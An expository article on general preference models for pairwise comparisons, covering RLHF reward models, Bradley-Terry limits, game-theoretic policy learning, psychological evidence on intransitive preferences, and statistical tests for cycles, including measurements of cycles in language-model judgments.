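# Learning from inconsistent pairwise comparisons: general preference models and their convergence guarantees

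## Pairwise comparisons, preference probabilities and games

A pairwise comparison is a judgment about which of two items is better. Psychologists and chess federations have long used such judgments to place items or players on a common scale, and developers of language models now use them as training data. Learning from pairwise comparisons means estimating, from a finite number of judgments, how likely people are to prefer each item to each other item, and then using that estimate to choose. The usual methods give every item a score, but scores cannot represent judgments that fit no ranking, such as when most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. In such cases it is also unclear what "the best item" means. Statisticians, game theorists and machine-learning researchers have all worked on this problem, and many of their results are convergence guarantees, which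 are proofs that a procedure gets ever closer to a stated target.

Suppose a language model gives three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. A randomly drawn judge prefers A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with probability 0.6, and C to A with probability 0.8.

### How comparisons train a language model

Developers mostly ask people to compare answers rather than mark each one out of ten, because people find comparing easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. An average query took three to five seconds, and in some domains people found comparing easier than giving a numerical score, with no loss of useful information. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) note in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that user feedback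 in web search is considerably more reliable as a relative judgment than as an absolute one. Another reason, which Lambert (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one takes far less skill than writing a good one. Some interfaces let the judge say how much better the winner is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce this to a win or loss before training.

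The standard way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) documents the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The developers first fine-tuned an existing model, GPT-3, on model answers from a team of about 40 contractors. They then took some 33,000 prompts and had the contractors rank between four and nine answers to each. Splitting a ranking of nine answers into pairs yields 36 comparisons. (Pairs cut from one ranking cannot contradict each other, so a cycle can enter such data only when different rankings cover the same or similar answers.) On these pairs the developers fitted a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number r(x, y). For each pair the fitting procedure tries to reduce the loss

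−log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is close to zero when the winner's score is far above the loser's, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the loser's score is higher. It depends only on differences in score, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Here the model acts as a policy, a probability distribution π over answers to a given prompt. Training does not pursue the score alone. It maximises

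(average of r(x, y) when y comes from π) − β · KL(π, μ),

where μ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before this step, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence KL(π, μ) is the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / μ(y) ). It is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. If μ gives A, B and C a third each, a policy that always answers A pays β · log 3, about 1.1β. Without the penalty the optimum would always give the highest-scoring answer, even where that score is a mistake of the reward model. The penalty was already part of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, in which judges picked the best of four answers.

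RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. According to Lambert, it mainly contributes to style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. People differ on these preferences. The InstructGPT contractors, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference data as ground truth, since two reasonable annotators may disagree and a judge may reward a confident wrong answer. A theory of such data therefore has to start from probabilities.

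### The preference function and its margins

For any two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, the preference function gives the probability P(y beats y′) that a randomly drawn judge prefers y. The probabilities for the two orders must add up to one, so P(y beats y′) = 1 − P(y′ beats y). An answer compared with itself gets one half, and a tie can count as half a win for each answer. For finitely many answers, these probabilities form the preference matrix. "A beats B" on its own means that P(A beats B) is above one half.

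Much of the theory is simpler in terms of margins. The margin of y over y′ is M(y, y′) = P(y beats y′) − 1/2. Swapping the two answers flips its sign, a property that mathematicians call skew-symmetry. For the three answers, with the row playing against the column, the margins are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| C | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |

Margins also indicate how hard it is to learn who beats whom, because a small margin is hard to tell from zero in a finite sample. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) use them this way in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*. After n independent comparisons of one pair, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an observed frequency, gives a 95% interval that extends √(log 40 / (2n)) to either side of the observed frequency. That distance shrinks to 0.3,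 the margin of C over A, after about 21 comparisons, and to 0.1, the margin of B over C, after about 185.

Dueling bandits is a branch of machine learning that goes back to work by Yue and Joachims in 2009. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to do well over many rounds. Researchers measure success by regret, the learner's total shortfall against a stated benchmark. When rewards are numerical, the benchmark is the option with the highest average reward, but the choice is less obvious for duels because the preferences may contain cycles.

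### Transitivity and the Bradley-Terry model

Preferences are transitive when "A beats B" and "B beats C" together imply "A beats C". For probabilities, this condition has weaker and stronger versions. If A beats B and B beats C, weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C with probability at least one half. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that P(A beats C) be at least the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C). In the example, P(A beats C) is 0.2, which violates both the weak condition (at least 0.5) and the strong condition (at least 0.7). A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and preferences that contain such a cycle are intransitive.

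The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, goes further than either condition. It gives each answer one score r and sets

P(y beats y′) = e^(r(y)) / ( e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y′)) ) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 0.85 gives about 0.7. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict a player's chance of winning from the difference in points. The loss in the RLHF recipe is this model's negative log-likelihood, so the usual reward model is a Bradley-Terry model whose scores come from a neural network. L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, with the cumulative normal curve in place of σ.

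Two lines show that one score per answer rules out cycles:

If A beats B and B beats C, a score r that ranks each winner above the loser must satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C). If C also beats A, r must satisfy r(C) > r(A), which contradicts this ordering.

The argument assumes only that, under σ, a probability above one half requires a higher score. Thurstone's curve, or any other that treats the two sides alike, therefore leads to the same contradiction, and neither more data nor a larger network removes it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this restriction to transitive preferences as a reason to move away from scalar rewards.

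The Bradley-Terry formula also fixes how strong the third preference must be, because the odds multiply along a chain. Odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and 3 to 2 for B over C imply 7 to 2 for A over C, a probability of about 0.78. Real preferences can therefore violate the model without forming a cycle. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. Buyers always choose the more economical car if it goes at least ten kilometres further on a litre, and otherwise decide by comfort, with some randomness. Cars 1 to 4 do 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their order of comfort is the same. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. In any model with one score per car, car 1's lead over car 2 must then exceed car 3's lead over car 4, so car 1 must beat car 3 at least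 as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4. No assignment of scores can reproduce these preferences, even though they have a clear ranking and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

If a Bradley-Terry model predicts comparisons poorly, it follows only that its formula is wrong for the data, and a cycle is just one possible reason. Shah and colleagues cite experiments, beginning in the 1950s, in which one-score models failed but strong stochastic transitivity usually held.

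A general preference model takes both answers as input and outputs P(y beats y′) directly, rather than giving each answer a single score, so its outputs need not fit a ranking. One way to build such a model is to give a language model the prompt and both answers, and fine-tune it on human choices to predict which answer people prefer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) proposes an alternative to RLHF that starts from such a model, partly because a population can have cyclic preferences even if every person in it has a consistent ranking.

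### Policies as players in a game

A cyclic preference matrix has no top answer. A policy need not settle on one answer, though, since it can mix them: half A and half B, say. The win rate of a policy π against a policy π′ is the probability that a judge prefers π's answer when each policy draws one answer independently:

P(π beats π′) = sum over all y and y′ of π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y beats y′).

Half A and half B, against a rival that always answers C, wins with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

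Munos and colleagues turn this into a game. Two players each submit a policy without seeing the other's. The first receives P(π beats π′) and the second receives the remainder, so the payoffs always add up to one. For finite games of this kind, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem states that the best win rate a player can guarantee when moving first, with the opponent free to respond, equals the best the same player could get when moving second. Both players here face the same table, so neither has an advantage and the common value must be one half. This means there is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, which Dudík and colleagues named the von Neumann winner. A pair of such policies is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing policy alone, hence the "Nash" in the later paper's title. The theorem does not settle whether such a policy should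 count as the best.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard. It is the most by which any rival's win rate against the policy exceeds one half:

exploitability(π) = (largest P(π′ beats π) over all policies π′) − 1/2.

To find a policy's strongest rival, it is enough to check rivals that always give the same answer, because a mixed rival's win rate is an average of the win rates of the answers it mixes and cannot exceed the largest of them. A policy that always answers A loses to C with probability 0.8, so its exploitability is 0.3. Always answering B loses to A with probability 0.7, which gives 0.2, and always answering C loses to B with probability 0.6, which gives 0.1. Mixing answers can lower exploitability further. If a policy gives each answer with probability one third, its strongest rival always answers C and wins 56.7% of the time, for an exploitability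 of about 0.067. A von Neumann winner has an exploitability of zero.

Papers use different units. Some report a duality gap, which is twice the exploitability when a policy plays against itself. Dudík and colleagues score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, which also doubles every margin.

The KL penalty carries over to the game. In the version of Munos and colleagues, the first player's payoff becomes

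P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ),

with a positive number τ in the role of β. Each side pays for moving away from the reference policy, and the other side collects the payment. This game has exactly one equilibrium policy, the penalised winner. The unpenalised game may have several, for instance when two answers are exact copies of each other. The penalised winner is generally not a von Neumann winner of the original game, because the penalty pulls it towards μ.

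### Two meanings of convergence

Algorithms for such games usually work by self-play, in which the policy trains on comparisons between its own answers, or between its answers and those of a closely related policy. A run of T rounds produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_T. Under a convergence guarantee, a policy derived from this sequence approaches a target, such as the von Neumann winner or the penalised winner, often at a known rate. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds if the error shrinks like 1/T, and a hundred times as many if it shrinks like 1/√T.

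In average-iterate convergence, the mixture of all policies so far approaches the target. This mixture picks one of the T policies at random and uses it to answer. In last-iterate convergence, π_T itself approaches the target. Fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s, can converge in the first sense but not the second. In each round, the learner plays a best response to the mixture of all earlier policies. In games like this one, the mixture is known to converge to an equilibrium, so its exploitability goes to zero. But there is always a best response that gives only a single answer. If the learner picks such a response each time, every policy is "always A", "always B" or "always C", and the latest one has an exploitability of at least 0.1 however long the run lasts.

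With three answers this hardly matters, since anyone can average three probabilities. But a large language model doesn't store its probabilities as a list that can be averaged, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not in general average their distributions over answers. A developer who wants the mixture therefore has to keep the past models and sample from them. Munos and colleagues cite the memory this would take as a reason to look for algorithms whose last policy converges.

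## Why people's comparisons conflict

A cycle in a preference matrix can come from careless mistakes in a small sample, from a careful judge who weighs several criteria, or from a panel of judges who each have a clear ranking but disagree with one another. The cycle alone does not show which of these produced it. The cause matters to a modeller because more data removes some of these conflicts and leaves others unchanged.

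### Conflicts within a single judge

Suppose a judge ranks A above B and B above C, but independently gets each pair wrong with probability e. Her three verdicts form a cycle if she errs only on A against C, or if she errs on both of the other pairs but not on that one. This happens with probability e(1 − e), or 9% of the time when e is 0.1. Asking her repeatedly reveals the ranking, since she gets each pair right more often than wrong. The errors multiply each margin by 1 − 2e, which brings it closer to zero without changing its sign. They cause the most conflict where the margins are already small. If judges choose at random between each pair of three equally good answers, the majority verdicts form a cycle one time in four, for any odd number of verdicts per pair.

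Some differences are too small to notice until they add up. Suppose a judge likes short answers but overlooks any difference of less than 30 words. Given answers of 200, 220 and 240 words, he calls the first two equal and the last two equal, yet prefers the first to the last, so his indifference is not transitive. If a tie counts as half a win, the shorter answer wins these three comparisons with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 1. There is no cycle, and length alone ranks the answers correctly. But a Bradley-Terry model would need equal scores for all three answers to match the ties, and would then predict 0.5 for the 200- and 240-word answers too.

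A person's preferences can form a cycle when they ignore small differences on one criterion and use a second criterion to decide those cases. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. The employer picks the applicant with the higher IQ score only if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, give an example with three applicants: A has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, B has an IQ of 117 and three years, and C has an IQ of 120 and none. The employer prefers A to B and B to C because of experience, but prefers C to A because their scores differ by five points. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It considers the criteria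 in order of importance, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter, but ignores small differences.

The employer starts from the same criterion every time, but a judge may also weigh criteria differently depending on the pair. In a 1974 experiment, Slovic and MacPhillamy found that people give a criterion more weight when both options have a score on it. Bar-Hillel and Margalit build an example on this finding, in which three students compete for a scholarship. Xavier has a top grade in English and a lower one in maths, Yasmin has a top grade in history and a lower one in English, and Zoe has a top grade in maths and a lower one in history. Each pair has only one subject in common. A committee that looks mainly at that subject will prefer Xavier to Yasmin for English, Yasmin to Zoe for history, and Zoe to Xavier for maths, so its preferences form a cycle.

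Cycles can arise even when a judge considers every criterion every time. Suppose A, B and C have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each answer's scores add up to 6, so a judge who compares totals has no preference. Another judge compares the answers one criterion at a time and gives a two-point gap less than twice the weight of a one-point gap, say √2 (about 1.41) times. A leads B by one point on accuracy and one on clarity but trails by two on brevity, so she favours A by 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59. By the same calculation, she prefers B to C and C to A.

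Tversky proved that judges of this type, who transform the difference on each criterion and add up the results, have transitive preferences only under strict conditions. With three or more criteria, every transformation must simply multiply the difference by a constant. With two, the transformations must be the same up to a change of unit. The employer's threshold is an extreme departure from these conditions. So is counting the criteria on which each option leads, which amounts to a majority vote among criteria. Such a vote can produce a cycle among twelve options even when each preferred option ranks higher on eleven of twelve equally important criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that an option with such a lead seems obviously better.

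### Consistent judges who disagree

The Marquis de Condorcet described the best-known cause in 1785. Three voters each have a clear ranking, from best to worst: ABC, BCA and CAB.

| Voter's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, by 2 to 1 | B, by 2 to 1 | C, by 2 to 1 |

Each voter's preferences are consistent, and nobody makes a mistake, but the majority preferences form a cycle because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

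Pooling consistent judges cannot produce every cycle. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so in a population of consistent judges the probabilities of the three statements add up to at most 2. Condorcet's voters reach exactly 2. In the cycle used throughout these sections, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 2.1, so at least a tenth of the judges must have cyclic preferences themselves. For example, these probabilities arise if 20% of judges rank the options ABC, 30% rank them BCA, 40% rank them CAB, and 10% prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

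Random error does not explain the total of 2.1 if it affects all judges alike. Such errors shrink the margins, so the probabilities without them would add up to even more than that. Sampling can explain it, though, because the limit assumes that the same mix of judges compares every pair. The total can exceed the limit if, say, specialists compare A with B while novices compare C with A.

A single person's choices can also form a majority cycle, like those of Condorcet's electorate. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a doctoral adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the venue closer to the room where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of three venues is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over a term, she favors A over B, B over C and C over A, each by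 two to one, although her ranking is consistent on any given day. Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices contain no majority cycle, but no mix of rankings could produce them, because A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time. A cycle in the totals is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for inconsistency in the individual judgments.

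### The experiments of May and Tversky

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, Kenneth May (1954) tested whether a person weighing several criteria can choose in a cycle, as Condorcet's electors can when they vote by majority. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time and without ties. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off. Candidate B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and candidate C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, all preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Of the other 45, 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence alone, according to Bar-Hillel and Margalit. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences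 even approximately.

The shared direction of the 17 cycles is weaker evidence than it looks. A student who ranks the candidates by intelligence but sometimes slips will produce this cycle more often than the opposite one, because it takes one slip rather than two. But slips have trouble explaining both the direction and the number of cycles. The 17 students are 27% of the total, while independent errors at a uniform rate produce cycles at most 25% of the time. They reach 25% only if everyone chooses at random, and then both directions would be equally common. Some of May's students probably did follow the majority of criteria, though the experiment was informal and the choices were hypothetical.

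Tversky tried to produce cycles reliably in individual people and did not try to measure how common they are. He used five gambles, in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The card for each gamble showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when comparing the first and last gambles.

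Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices showed this tendency. Each judged every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six showed cycles, all in the predicted direction. One of the six chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. By Tversky's test, weak stochastic transitivity failed for five of the eight. When he explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

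The pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles, as expected if people have a threshold. Of 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and 8 when he cut the steps in the prize to 10 cents.

In another experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between hypothetical college applicants, each with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The higher an applicant's intellectual rank, the lower the other two. Tversky kept the 15 students who mostly went by intellect when the gap was large and by the other criteria when it was small. He then built new applicants around each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of the triples in their choices were cyclic, compared with 20% expected under weak stochastic transitivity and 30% under the lexicographic semiorder. The instructions may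 have encouraged students to use this rule, because they described intellectual ability as the most important factor and warned that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. One student, shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but when Tversky explained the rule, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

### How much of it is true intransitivity?

Researchers have cited Tversky's experiments for decades as proof that individual preferences can be intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues dispute this for two reasons. First, a person whose ranking changes from session to session can produce majority cycles without ever having an intransitive preference. Second, Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution for his test, and that with the right one only one participant's violation remained significant.

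Regenwetter and colleagues then asked whether each participant's choices could come from strict rankings that change between choices. Six of the eight participants exceeded the limit that such rankings impose, but only one did so significantly. The person who took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one 15% of the time exceeded it in six triples. In the worst triple, the frequencies added up to 2.15, above the limit of 2, but chance could easily explain this with 20 choices per pair. They also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected, using Tversky's gambles at updated prices and two new sets. Two of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set showed a significant violation, both from the same student. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three.

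Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober reached a similar conclusion in *Transitive in Our Preferences, But Transitive in Different Ways* (2014). They found that most people's choices fit some transitive model, though not all the same one. Birnbaum (2010) tested the lexicographic semiorder on risky choices and found that few people's choices fit any version of it. In *Risky decision making* (2016), Birnbaum and co-authors judge the earlier evidence for systematic cycles inconclusive. Wang, He and He returned to May's subject in *Transitive mate preferences*, having people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners for short-term and long-term relationships. They compared four transitive models with four that allow cycles and report that every transitive model fit better overall.

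Other evidence points to intransitive preferences. In a 2005 Bayesian re-analysis, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models of Tversky's data, and his own account performed best. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out models in which a person moves between rankings. Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, found that cycles can be the most common pattern when the lotteries are designed to produce them. A person who always chooses the lottery more likely to pay the larger amount can have cyclic preferences. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, another 1, 6 or 8, and another 3, 5 or 7. All of them pay 5 on average, but the first pays more than the second in five of the nine possible combinations of prizes, as does the second against the third, and the third against the first.

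The critics make the stronger case about how common individual cycles are. Tversky preselected his participants and designed his gambles to produce cycles, and unselected people facing the same gambles seldom show them clearly. But a good fit to a model of changing rankings doesn't prove that a person has a ranking at every moment, since someone who follows a threshold rule part of the time can produce the same frequencies. This uncertainty matters less to a modeller than to a psychologist, because a cycle in the preference matrix rules out a single score per answer however the judges made their choices.

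### How likely cycles become as answers multiply

Training data for language models pools many judges, so Condorcet's cause may matter even if individual cycles are rare. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate how often pooling alone leads to a cycle. In their model, each of m judges has a strict ranking of n answers, and the rankings are independent of one another. The simplest version, called impartial culture, makes all possible rankings equally likely. With at least three judges and three answers,

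P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on neither m nor n. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore falls exponentially as answers multiply.

Majority cycles become more likely as judges rank more answers. Three judges can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, of which 12, or one in 18, produce a majority cycle. If they rank 36 answers, these can be divided into 12 separate triples. Under impartial culture the triples are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)^12, about 50%. With 120 answers and 40 triples it is about 10%. The chance of having no cycles at all is even lower, because the answers also form thousands of overlapping triples.

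Liu and colleagues call the assumption of equally likely rankings strong and often unrealistic, and extend the result to the Luce model. In this model, each answer i has a positive weight λᵢ, and a judge builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each answer with a probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. The exponential bound still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, though its constants depend on those numbers and on m. Cycles are much rarer with only three answers. In a simulation over all the ways to divide a population among the six rankings, about 6% of the divisions led to a cycle.

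Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, a reward model cannot capture human preferences. Whether this follows depends on whose preferences the model is meant to capture. In the Luce model, a randomly drawn judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry model, with log λ as the score. An unlimited number of such judges would produce no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a panel of fixed size splits by chance on answers of nearly equal weight, and the number of these near-ties grows with the number of answers. The cycles are genuine if a developer wants to satisfy those particular m people, but if the panel is a sample of a wider public, they are sampling noise that more judges would remove.

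Real judges also agree more often than impartial culture implies. Two judges with random rankings would agree on a pair half the time, but the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. Agreement would be at that level if every pair split the judges 84 to 16. Consistent judges cannot form a cycle from majorities that large, because three shares of 0.84 add up to 2.52, above the limit of 2. Any cycles from pooling must therefore involve pairs on which people split more evenly.

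Whether majority preferences form a cycle depends on how judges disagree as well as how much. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities do not cycle if the options lie along a single line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from a personal ideal. Judges who differ only in how long they want an answer to be would meet this condition. Judges who differ over accuracy, warmth and brevity at once may not, and blocs with different priorities can produce a cycle that persists however many people join the panel. Neither version of Liu and colleagues' model includes such blocs, so its probabilities are of little use for estimating how common these lasting cycles are.

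### Treating each cause

Random error is easy to handle. Repeated comparisons of the same pair, or a model that pools information across pairs, will average it out, and a single score per answer may work very well. Differences that judges don't notice need a little more care. Judges give more information when they can declare a tie than when they must choose, and a formula less rigid than Bradley-Terry can then fit their judgments. A ranking still exists as long as no other criterion breaks the ties.

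Conflicts between criteria don't average out over repeated comparisons, because a judge who follows the same rule each time repeats the same cycle. One remedy is to ask about each criterion separately. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models as judges in *Back to Blackwell* and found fewer cycles, though some remained. Someone must then decide how to combine the criteria, and combining them separately for each pair can bring the cycle back. Adding up fixed scores for each option avoids cycles, but it replaces the judges' verdicts with the modeller's own rule.

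Researchers disagree about whether removing a cycle from people's choices corrects or distorts them. Many people want to revise their choices once they notice a cycle, which suggests treating it as a mistake. Bar-Hillel and Margalit respond that transitivity is a strong requirement but other considerations can override it, and that removing a cycle can do more harm than keeping it. A modeller who wants to predict the judgments people actually give needs a general preference model.

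When people disagree with each other, it helps to record who made each judgment. Giving each of Condorcet's voters a separate set of scores fits all of their choices perfectly. But if a language model gives everyone the same answer, that answer still has to be based on the pooled majorities, which form a cycle. Collecting more judgments measures the majorities more precisely but doesn't remove the cycle. With three thousand voters divided equally among the same three rankings, A would still beat B by two to one, B would beat C, and C would beat A.

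## Testing whether the conflict is more than noise

A modeller sees only votes, which can form a cycle even when the probabilities behind them fit a ranking. Before rejecting a model that gives each answer a single score, the modeller needs to know how many cycles to expect from chance.

### How many cycles chance produces

Suppose a Bradley-Terry model describes three answers exactly: A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.69. A randomly drawn judge votes on each pair, independently of the other votes. The three votes form a cycle if they go A over B, B over C and C over A, or if all three go the other way. The chance of this is

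0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.22.

More than a fifth of such triples will look cyclic, although the answers have a clear ranking.

The calculation is simpler in margins. If a, b and c are the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A, then

P(cyclic votes) = (1/2 + a)(1/2 + b)(1/2 + c) + (1/2 − a)(1/2 − b)(1/2 − c) = 1/4 + ab + bc + ca.

Judges who choose at random have margins of zero, so their votes are cyclic 25% of the time. In the usual example the margins are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so the rate is 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06, or 36%.

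Under strong stochastic transitivity the rate cannot exceed 25%. To see why, label the answers so that neither a nor b is negative. The margin of A over C, which is −c, must then be at least as large as both. Write M for the larger of a and b, and m for the smaller. Since c is at most −M,

ab + c(a + b) ≤ Mm − M(M + m) = −M²,

which is never positive. A true cycle has three positive margins, so its rate is always above 25%.

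The bound covers the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, and because it holds for every triple, it also holds for an average over many triples. But a rate above 25% does not prove a cycle. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time, the votes are cyclic half the time, yet the ranking ABC is consistent with all of these probabilities. Only a rate above 50% rules out weak stochastic transitivity. An average below 25% is also inconclusive, since many orderly triples can outweigh a few cyclic ones.

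The direction of the cycles is also informative. Under a Bradley-Terry model both directions are equally likely, because the odds around the loop multiply to one. In the usual example the odds multiply to 7/3 × 3/2 × 4 = 14, so 14 cycles go one way for every one that goes the other.

### Votes that can show a cycle

Many preference data sets contain only one pair of answers per prompt, so no analysis can find a cycle in them. If each answer appears in only one comparison, a Bradley-Terry model can match any probability by setting the difference in scores to the log odds. More generally, Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that matching scores exist exactly when the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, a condition that data without loops always meet.

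A test therefore needs votes on all three pairs of a triple:

1. Choose the triples before seeing any votes.
2. Collect repeated, independent votes on each pair, and randomise which answer appears first.
3. Count the triples whose votes are cyclic.
4. Fit the best transitive model to the same votes, and simulate new votes from it many times, with the same number of votes per pair.
5. Compare the observed count with the simulated counts. If it exceeds 95% of them, noise around that model is a poor explanation.

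The order of presentation matters because some judges, especially language models, favour one position. A judge who always picks the answer shown first has no preference among the answers, but produces a cycle every time if the pairs appear as A then B, B then C, and C then A. If the order within each pair is random, this judge produces a cycle 25% of the time, the same rate as coin flips.

The result also depends on whether the same person judges all three pairs in a triple. If each of Condorcet's three voters does so, no triple is cyclic. If a voter is drawn at random for each pair, the votes are cyclic (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3 of the time. Giving a whole triple to one voter tests that voter's consistency, and the votes may not be independent, since people remember what they have just chosen. Drawing a new voter for each pair tests the pooled preference matrix, which a reward model has to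 fit.

What a positive result means depends on which transitive model is tested. For the usual example, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model treats A and B as equal, has C beat each of them 60% of the time, and predicts cyclic votes in 24% of triples. The best fit under weak stochastic transitivity changes only the probability that B beats C, from 60% to 50%, and predicts 31%. The true rate is 36%, which is 12 percentage points above the first prediction but only 5 above the second. A positive result is therefore easier to get when testing against Bradley-Terry alone, but it establishes less, because preferences with a clear ranking can also violate that model.

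Testing a single triple takes many votes. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it takes about 150 votes to tell a probability of 0.6 from 0.5, and about 600 to tell 0.55 from 0.5. A cycle requires all three probabilities to be above one half, so the pair closest to one half determines how many votes are needed. In the usual example, 150 votes on each pair would come to 450 for a single prompt. Spreading the votes over many prompts takes fewer in total. If every prompt had a cycle as strong as this one, about 100 prompts with three votes each would distinguish 36% from 25%. But real data mix cyclic and orderly triples, so comparing the data with a fitted model is more useful than comparing them with the 25% line.

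### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Most of the recent measurements are of language models, which developers often use instead of people to compare answers. Researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, so they can easily collect the votes they need.

In the most thorough test, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

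Chawla and colleagues wanted to test all random utility models with independent noise at once. In such a model, each item has a fixed score, every comparison adds a random error to each score, and the higher total wins. If the errors all follow the same distribution, strong stochastic transitivity must hold. They ordered the items by Borda score and measured how far each triple fell short of that condition. Their null model allowed any increasing curve to relate the difference in Borda scores to the probability of winning. They fitted the curve to the data and simulated 1,000 sets of votes.

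The observed shortfall was larger than the simulations allowed in nearly all combinations of model and task. Repeating the test within each fixed wording and order gave the same result, usually with the smallest p-value possible with 1,000 simulations. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

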